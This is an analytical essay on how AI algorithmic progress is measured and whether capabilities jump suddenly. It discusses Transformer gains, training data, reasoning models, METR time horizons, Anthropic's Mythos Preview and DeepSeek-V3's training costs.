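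Parker Whitfill raised a more damaging objection in 2025. Estimates of this kind assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, but some have better methods and data than others. If those laboratories also use more compute, it is hard to separate the effect of better software from the effect of more compute statistically. The estimates could be too high or too low, and true progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 review for Epoch AI.

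A simpler approach is to find models that reach the same score at different dates and compare their training compute. With few models to compare, the resulting estimate can be very inaccurate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

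### One large invention and many refinements

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. Most current language models use the Transformer, a design introduced in 2017. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes text one piece at a time. In tests called ablations, the team trained a very small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped out one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss (error in predicting text).

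Most of the components mattered little. A better way of encoding word order brought a gain of 1.44, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) brought 1.67, and changing where the network rescales its internal signals brought 1.87. Different schedules for the size of the weight adjustments made almost no difference.

Together the components achieved even less than these figures suggest. Multiplying their separate gains, including the gain from moving from LSTM to Transformer, predicts a combined gain of 21.7 times at this small scale, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For four refinements made after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than an original Model T because its other parts no longer suit the engine, so the test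 would exaggerate how much engines have improved. A laboratory that saves up several refinements for one release should expect a smaller jump than their separate test results imply.

The Transformer behaved differently. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and found that loss fell as a power of compute. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, the loss was proportional to *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs and *C*^−0.093 for Transformers. To match an LSTM trained with compute *C*, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to

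*C*^(0.067/0.093) ≈ *C*^0.72

and the gain, *C* divided by this amount, grows as *C*^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it. The measurements fit: the gain was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower level, which an LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach. Stripping the later refinements out of the Transformer hardly changed its exponent, so they appear to help small and large models about equally.

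A second scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake about how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation for a larger model, so that a tenfold increase would go to a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The two rules perform similarly at the sizes Kaplan tested, but the difference grows as computation increases.

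Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading model's compute budget in 2023. At that scale they attribute a gain of 352 to the Transformer, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 to everything else they counted, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, the Chinchilla correction for most of the rest, and all the other refinements together for 12%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the older estimate of 22,000. Better data, many small inventions the team did not test, or error in the extrapolation might explain the difference.

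This estimate could well be wrong, because the 2023 compute budget is more than ten thousand times larger than those used in the experiments. Ho described an earlier version of the paper, which extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP, as "heroically extrapolating". Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. LSTMs might also scale better than they did in these experiments, because few people have worked on tuning large ones.

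The estimate of total progress is less certain than the finding that a few inventions account for most of it. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up more than half of the total throughout that range. The paper may understate the role of scale, because it treats mixture-of-experts, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies that put the gain for large models at sevenfold and twentyfold and find that it rises with compute.

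### How one invention can look like steady progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a hypothetical case to illustrate how scale affects measured algorithmic progress. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, the usual method would measure tenfold algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved an algorithm.

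Gundlach and colleagues make the same point using annual growth rates. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A series of otherwise identical Transformers trained with compute growing at that rate appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an earlier Transformer.

This is encouraging for incremental release. If a method's benefit depends on compute, and companies need years to build data centres, then a single invention will improve models gradually. Frequent releases can pass those improvements on to users in small steps, as they do with gains from new chips.

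Some of the benefit still arrives at once. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was already worth a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. We can judge such a step by how long ordinary growth in compute, at 4.1-fold a year, would take to match it. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and "every once in a while" about tenfold.

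| Improvement | Gain | Growth in compute that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent small find | 1.2 | 1.5 months |
| Medium find | 2 | 6 months |
| Chinchilla correction, at 2023 compute | 3.7 | 11 months |
| Rare large find | 10 | 20 months |
| Transformer, at 2017 compute | 77 | 3 years |

A company that releases a model every two months would barely notice the small advances against its normal growth, but a tenfold advance would stand out under any release schedule. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figures count some progress twice, for example when engineers restore the efficiency that a cluster lost as it grew. That would make large advances rarer than the figures suggest, though Amodei, who heads a leading laboratory, says that they do happen.

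The Transformer's 77-fold gain caused little public disruption in 2017, probably because few people used language models then. A comparable gain today would affect a product with more than a billion potential users and a large industry built on it.

### When the benefit would not be gradual

An invention's benefit is spread over years only if researchers make the invention while compute is still scarce. Forethought observes that a scale-dependent method worth a factor of 3 today might be worth a factor of 100 if researchers discovered it later and applied it to much larger training runs. At the rate measured for Transformers and LSTMs, that increase would take about nine years of normal growth in compute. Users would receive the improvement over those nine years if researchers discovered the method today, but in a single model if they discovered it at the end of that period.

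Policies that let chips accumulate while holding back algorithms make large jumps more likely. Forethought's example is AI 2040, a plan under which the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. If the gain from an undiscovered method grew with compute as the Transformer's did, finding the method at the end of that period would bring a gain nearly fifty times larger than finding it at the start. A laboratory's idle chips create a milder version of the problem, since adding them to a training run also increases the gain from a method whose benefit grows with scale.

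However, a method that becomes more valuable with scale also becomes harder to miss. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a very poor implementation would then beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, so somebody would soon discover it. The Chinchilla correction seems to have happened this way. Byrnes notes that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. In a crowded field with large amounts of compute, delays long enough to produce a hundredfold jump should be uncommon.

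Developers also find it harder to foresee an algorithmic advance when its benefit depends on scale. Such a method can look unremarkable in a small test, and some methods may even do worse than existing ones until the model is large enough. The developer then learns how good the method is only by doing a large training run, and releasing the previous model to the public would not have revealed it.

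### How much comes from better data

Scale dependence cannot explain all algorithmic progress. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate includes post-training, where reasoning methods have brought large gains. Ho does not put much weight on the exact number.

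If efficiency improved tenfold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks much of the difference comes from better training data, and credits Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) with the best argument for this. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages, but they now process their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Ho adds that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

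Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They took a published recipe for building models and a public text collection from each stage between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text alone gave a 12.0-fold gain, and the newer recipes alone gave 3.7-fold. Improving both together gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is a third of the product of the two separate gains, so here too multiplying them overstates the total.

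The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its result may not hold for leading models. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text, while very large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also left out AI-generated text and all reinforcement learning. They think better recipes may have contributed most by preventing the instabilities and memory shortages that would otherwise stop large training runs. This benefit does not appear when both recipes train a small model successfully.

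OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a small open project, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering optimisations for 2.5 and better data for 8. These are rough judgements, and he says he has never trained a language model himself, but they show how several moderate improvements can combine to produce a large reduction in cost.

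Better data probably favours gradual progress, because companies buy, write and filter text a batch at a time, and no single batch is likely to transform a model. But better data can also make an existing method much more effective. Millidge describes the success of reinforcement learning as partly a data breakthrough, because the method needs a model that already succeeds at some tasks, so that there is something to reward. It achieves very little with weaker models, so although researchers had known about it for years, it began to produce large gains only after pretraining improved.

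### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind plans its safety work on the assumption that general capabilities will rise fairly predictably with compute, data and research effort, with no large jumps relative to these inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this approximate continuity. If AI systems took over research and multiplied the effort going into it, capabilities could still leap within months, so one release may differ greatly from the next even if the assumption holds.

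Google DeepMind can accept sudden improvements in a model's skills under three conditions. The model must not go from complete failure to reliable success in one step, because the dangers that most concern the company require a model to carry out long, complex plans reliably. The improvements must also be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and confined to narrow skills, so that weaknesses elsewhere still limit what the model can do.

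The evidence for continuity comes mainly from broad benchmarks. One study cited in the DeepMind paper predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. Another was off by up to 20 points when it projected scores across a tenfold increase in compute. Scores on individual tasks are more erratic, but the DeepMind team found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one generation. Two examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to be difficult for language models. Both jumps followed increases in training compute of roughly tenfold or more.

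Most of this evidence concerns making models larger and is much less informative about new training methods. According to the paper, a radically different technique could bring a discontinuous improvement, and a paradigm change would force the company to rethink its approach, but large jumps are unlikely. The paper's argument is that thousands of researchers now divide AI into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If solving any of them is enough, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, which varies less than the individual contributions do.

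The Transformer is a difficult case for this argument, because that one invention accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A defender can answer that far fewer people and much less money were involved in 2017. This is a good answer for improvements to the existing design, since researchers have studied it heavily and have probably found the easy ones already, so the rest will probably come in smaller steps. There is less reason to expect small steps from someone who abandons the design altogether.

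*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes how capabilities can jump without a new model. Someone outside a company might find a way to prompt its models, or to connect them to other software, that makes them far more capable. If the technique works through ordinary paid access, every customer can use it immediately, before the company has tested the result for safety. Frequent release does not prevent this, and it gives outsiders stronger models to try such techniques on.

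### How often other technologies jump

Google DeepMind supports its view with a study of older technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, such as the size of ships. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Fifteen of the trends contained a jump equal to more than 100 years of progress. Many of these jumps rested on thin data about the earlier trend, but *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events passed a stricter test. About a third of the trends contained at least one jump that large and clear.

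AI Impacts picked trends that its researchers already suspected of containing jumps, so it offers its figure of a third as a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. It also warns that its data probably contain many minor errors. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and its author supposed that a third of these would pass a stricter test, which would leave about 8%. Both figures cover long stretches of a technology's history, so the chance of a jump in any one year is much lower.

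These base rates suggest that century-sized jumps are rare, but smaller jumps matter more for a release schedule. By the measure used in the table above, the Transformer was worth about three years of growth in compute, well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. A jump worth a century of progress is barely conceivable in a field where compute grows fourfold a year. A step worth one or two years could still leave legislators and safety teams unprepared, and the study was not designed to find such steps.

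### A new paradigm

Byrnes expects a much larger jump than any in the history of language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that language models will never become superintelligent (able to work things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field), but that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the human brain, eventually will. His main evidence is the brain. The human cortex consists largely of one repeated structure, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome, yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. He infers that general intelligence can be produced in a fairly simple way that nobody has yet found.

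Byrnes thinks such a system would need very little compute, perhaps a single gaming graphics card even for training. Once it began to do anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to make it superintelligent. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress based on language models, a similar advance takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes thinks the step to superintelligence would take at most two years, and that a single training run might take a system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within a week.

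Byrnes's 2026 post uses the history of language models to support this forecast. If improving them had required thousands of separate inventions, a new paradigm would probably need a similar number, which would take time. Byrnes believes the core learning algorithm improved only about tenfold between 2018 and 2026, after the Transformer was introduced. He takes this as a sign that researchers get close to the best version of an idea soon after they have it. He admits the analogy is weak evidence. Gundlach's results fit Byrnes's account of the past, but they come from methods that improve with more compute, while Byrnes's prediction is about a method that needs hardly any compute.

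Byrnes also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, to show that an idea can stay undiscovered for a long time despite a large reward.

Critics of the forecast doubt that the new paradigm would arrive complete. Researchers would probably build a crude version first, and companies could run it on enormous clusters, or combine it with language models, long before anyone could train it on one graphics card. Evolution built the brain through changes that were each useful, which suggests that partial versions of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. A simple idea can also take years to develop. The basic design of a language model fits into a few dozen pages, but turning it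 into today's systems took a great deal of work.

Byrnes replies that nobody will pay much attention to early versions, because language models will already do everything those versions can, and do it better. He thinks most of the work will be done by the time the new system can do something language models cannot. This is possible, but only if the remaining problems are easy. Byrnes thinks they will be, mainly because he believes general intelligence has a fairly simple core. He adds that once researchers understand in outline how the brain works things out, they could quickly find any missing details in the enormous existing neuroscience literature.

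If Byrnes is right, incremental release would have almost no effect on the jump. The new system would be cheap enough to develop without revenue from customers, and its engineers would gain more from improving it than from turning it into a product. He therefore expects it to reach superintelligence before any public release, and perhaps before much use inside the company. The one way he sees to slow the process is for a single group that is far ahead of everyone else, and able to keep its methods secret, to use its lead for careful testing. He thinks that would gain months at best.

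## Two tests: reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview

Two training advances came when companies were already releasing models every few months. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Reasoning training brought a moderate jump followed by faster progress, and much of its benefit reached the public over several releases. Mythos Preview put Anthropic about five months ahead of its own earlier trend in a single jump, and the company has not said how it did this.

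### What changed with o1

Models such as GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To make o1, OpenAI fine-tuned a model on examples of worked reasoning and then used reinforcement learning to improve its chain of thought. The resulting model reasons better than GPT-4o and spends much longer on each question.

Epoch AI thinks this extra training added less than 20% to the compute that had gone into the original model. In August 2025 it estimated how many times more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 without the new method. It plotted the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, fitted an S-shaped curve, and read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score. Dividing that figure by GPT-4o's compute gives the compute-equivalent gain. The gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a test of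 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

A tenfold gain equals about 20 months of ordinary growth in compute. Epoch AI thought this gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these tests. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest it was smaller, since they estimated the Transformer's gain at about 77-fold even at 2017 levels of compute.

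Part of the gain from reasoning comes from using more compute when the model answers. Epoch AI could separate this from the effect of training because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean roughly threefold from each. Longer thinking is expensive because the model generates much more text. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

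These estimates are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model was based on, and few models had both published scores and known compute. Epoch AI also ignored improvements in pretraining over the same period, so its figure is probably too low.

The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models were hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, and OpenAI found little improvement in personal writing and editing. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. This cannot be the full explanation, because reasoning models also beat a larger conventional model on a test of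 open-ended, creative answers. Still, switching from GPT-4o to o1 in 2024 gave programmers a large jump in capability and novelists almost none.

### A step and a steeper slope

A new method can add a one-off step *S* to capability, or it can raise *g*, the rate of steady progress. Frequent releases help much more in the second case.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for both effects in four measures of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; the length of task that AI agents can complete; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. For three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models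 and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration. It gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that companies have not trained for. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

Across all the leading models, Epoch AI found that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. For a company that releases a model every two months, the faster rate raises the steady part of each release from about 1.3 points to 2.5, which is still small.

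The break in the index comes five months before o1, so reasoning training is at best part of the explanation. In those same months, companies also began using more reinforcement learning in general and more compute for each answer. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well as the two lines did. There is good evidence that progress accelerated, but weaker evidence that it accelerated in a single step when reasoning models arrived.

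More frequent model releases can distort such measurements, because they add data points to the recent period and can make a simple fit overstate progress. Epoch AI still found the acceleration when it tested for this by drawing a line between successive record-holders and taking a value for every day, so that months with many releases counted no more than months with few.

Early release made the improvement from reasoning models more gradual. OpenAI released a preview of o1, then the full version, then a stronger successor, o3, in April 2025. If it had withheld the method until o3 was ready, users would have received the whole improvement at once. Incremental release worked well for this method because the first version was far from its best, and OpenAI needed further training runs to get the rest of the benefit. Other companies, including DeepSeek, also helped by soon releasing their own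 reasoning models, so no single developer controlled the pace for long.

Some observers had expected a much larger jump once companies applied reinforcement learning at scale. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled thinking there were good arguments that by August 2025 AI agents would complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours. GPT-5, released that month, could complete tasks that take a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

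### How long a task AI agents can complete

Greenblatt's figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying several to attempt it. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes measures task difficulty by the time human experts need, and agents usually finish much faster.

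Horizons have grown exponentially, and the doubling time has shortened.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 alone | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The last row comes from METR's most recent report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It shows a growth rate roughly double the long-run rate, reached in stages over about two years. That looks more like gradual acceleration than a single jump, although a modest jump could easily go undetected in the data.

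The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend barely changed because an error that affects every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. But if METR hired stronger experts for its harder tasks, the trend would be wrong as well, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

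Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest (METR 2026). In early February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for that horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

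METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026 but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could not tell whether the model was a jump. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The rise from 12 hours to 27 in nine months is weak evidence of a marked slowdown, because METR measured the two on different tasks.

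### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the document in which it reports a model's tests, tries to measure the jump with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing and places models and tests on a common scale. In a standard form, a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty *b* with probability

σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

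where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores together. The index can then rank two models that have never taken the same test.

Anthropic fitted its version of the index to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks were Anthropic's own. Few models have scores in both the public data and Anthropic's benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked, and Anthropic warns against comparing its numbers with the public index.

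On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 stands at about 153 points in early February 2026 and Mythos Preview at about 161 in early April. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that followed nine days later, makes it possible to divide this rise. Anthropic drew a line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line. For the two months between releases, this gives

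*gT* = 13.6 × 2/12 ≈ 2.3

*S* ≈ 5.8

*gT* + *S* ≈ 8.1

Steady progress explains just over a quarter of the rise. The rest equals about five months of progress at the old rate. If Anthropic had released a new model every week that spring, and one of them had contained the whole advance, that release would still have brought a rise of about six points.

It is unclear whether there was one advance or several, since Anthropic uses both "the advances" and "the advance" in the same paragraph of the system card. If several discoveries produced the 5.8 points, the company might have been able to release models with only some of them. But it would have had to train those models, because a company that puts all its recent discoveries into one very large training run has no intermediate version to release.

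Mowshowitz suspects in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than usual. Employees began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If Anthropic had announced earlier models only two weeks after employees began using them, its best internal model would have been a month further ahead of its best released model than before, and the jump inside the company would have been nearly seven points.

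### What an average can hide

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its cybersecurity abilities. In the company's tests, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic called this a striking leap over its earlier models. A five-month gain on a broad index can therefore include a much larger gain in one dangerous skill, which a safety team needs to know about.

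Scores on other tests changed by quite different amounts. Anthropic also gave its models open-ended AI research tasks, and the first two listed here have no fixed maximum score.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making language-model training faster (average speedup) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (best score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
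| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

On the robot task, Mythos Preview looks like a clear break from earlier models. On the training task, the larger jump came in February with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the ordinary way. Opus 4.6 doubled the score of Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6's score by only about half.

### How much the slope ratio can tell

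To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fitted two connected straight lines to its record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with the lines meeting at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The higher ratio mostly reflects where Anthropic chose to have the lines meet.

A single step produces a larger slope ratio when the later line covers less time. If the break is at Opus 4.6, the later line covers two months, and the excess of 5.8 points adds about 35 points a year to its slope. If the break is at Opus 4.5, the line covers four and a half months, and the same excess adds only about 15. Anthropic's slopes follow this pattern, rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year with the later break and from 15.5 to 28.8 with the earlier one. We can't tell from either ratio whether the next model will also be above the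 old line.

Anthropic stresses that the error bars around Mythos Preview are wide. Most of its benchmarks had become too easy, which makes ability harder to estimate. Under the formula above, with *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit stronger scores 73%. But a model three units above the difficulty scores 95%, and one four units above scores 98%. A few faulty questions could swamp a difference that small. To measure Mythos Preview precisely, Anthropic would have needed more tests that the model often failed.

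The choice of benchmarks is another weakness, which Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty. The company used the tests it normally tracks, and these may resemble the tasks it trains its models to do. It recalculated the index 100 times with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and also tried removing whole families of tests. These checks would detect if the result depended on a few benchmarks, but not if the collection as a whole favoured Anthropic's models.

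Even so, the step is probably real. Anthropic also recalculated the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break at release. The earlier trend had been steady, and the cyber results are consistent with the index. The estimate of 5.8 points is much less certain. Anthropic's two system cards are not quite consistent on it, since a slope of 67.4 points a year would mean a rise of about 11 points in two months instead of eight.

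### A discovery or a bigger model

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of progress as a dangerous threshold. The company acknowledged that this account was its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support in public, because describing the advances would reveal valuable research. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but readers of the system card cannot tell whether the advances were in the learning method, the data or the engineering of large training runs.

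Mowshowitz's simpler explanation is that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a bigger model. Leaked material had earlier described a new tier of Claude models, larger than the Opus line. Opus 4.7's performance fits this explanation. It was only one point above the old trend, within the margin of error, as expected if a model of roughly the old size had kept improving at the old rate. If Anthropic had found a new method that took little compute and worked at any size, Opus 4.7 might have benefited as well.

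The timing weakens this inference. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have settled how to train it before the new method was ready. The method would also help the largest model most if its benefit grows with scale. The two explanations are compatible, because people may have had to solve hard research problems before a model that large would train well.

Release policy depends partly on which explanation is right. A developer decides how large a model to train, so it can foresee a jump from size and reduce it by training and releasing an intermediate model, though this takes time and money. A developer surprised by the strength of a new method may not get that chance. If Mowshowitz is right, the April 2026 jump came partly from a business decision, which makes it weaker evidence that gradual release fails to prevent jumps from unexpected algorithmic advances.

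### The trend after April 2026

For some weeks the public saw little sign of a jump. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* that Opus 4.7 beat the leading public models on several benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. In late May Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview either. Anthropic then released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 was for trusted partners. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ranked that model no higher overall than Fable 5.

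By September the public index was close to its earlier path. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra, the leading model that month, a score of 166, with Claude Fable 5.1 two points behind. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025. That is a rise of 16 points in about 13 months, or about 15 points a year, which matches the rate Epoch AI had found for the period after April 2024. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new data arrive, but it gives no sign that progress in public releases became four times as fast, or even twice as fast.

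Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that account because they lie on a steeper line. Mowshowitz reports that estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in a later card and about 1.9 times with the newest internal models.

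The last of these estimates accompanied METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's growing role in research, which Anthropic had ruled out as the cause of the April jump. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, several models above the old trend line are better evidence of a lasting acceleration than Mythos Preview alone was.

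A lasting acceleration makes the gain between releases larger if the schedule stays the same. At 1.9 times the old rate of 13.6 points a year, two months of steady progress add 4.3 points instead of 2.3, not counting any new discovery. Anthropic could bring the gain back to its former size by releasing a model about every month, but its safety staff would then have half as long to learn from each one.

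## Cheap reproduction by rivals after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free, downloadable reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. OpenAI had previewed o1, which it sold access to, only four months earlier. Although R1 did not advance the frontier, the shock of its release cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by about a sixth. OpenAI had released o1 in steps, in line with its strategy, but this did not prevent the shock and may have helped DeepSeek catch up.

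### V3 and its price

R1 builds on V3, a more conventional language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes V3's low cost to both model design and engineering.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (the unit of text a model reads or writes). Mixture-of-experts designs like this one waste computing power when some parts of the network receive too many tokens and others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty during training to even out the load, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the routing after every training step, making overloaded parts slightly less likely to receive tokens and idle parts slightly more likely.

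The engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but are faster to process and take up less memory. They scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them. To make the finished model cheaper to run, they compressed the record of earlier text that it stores while generating output.

DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens accounted for nearly all of that time and took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

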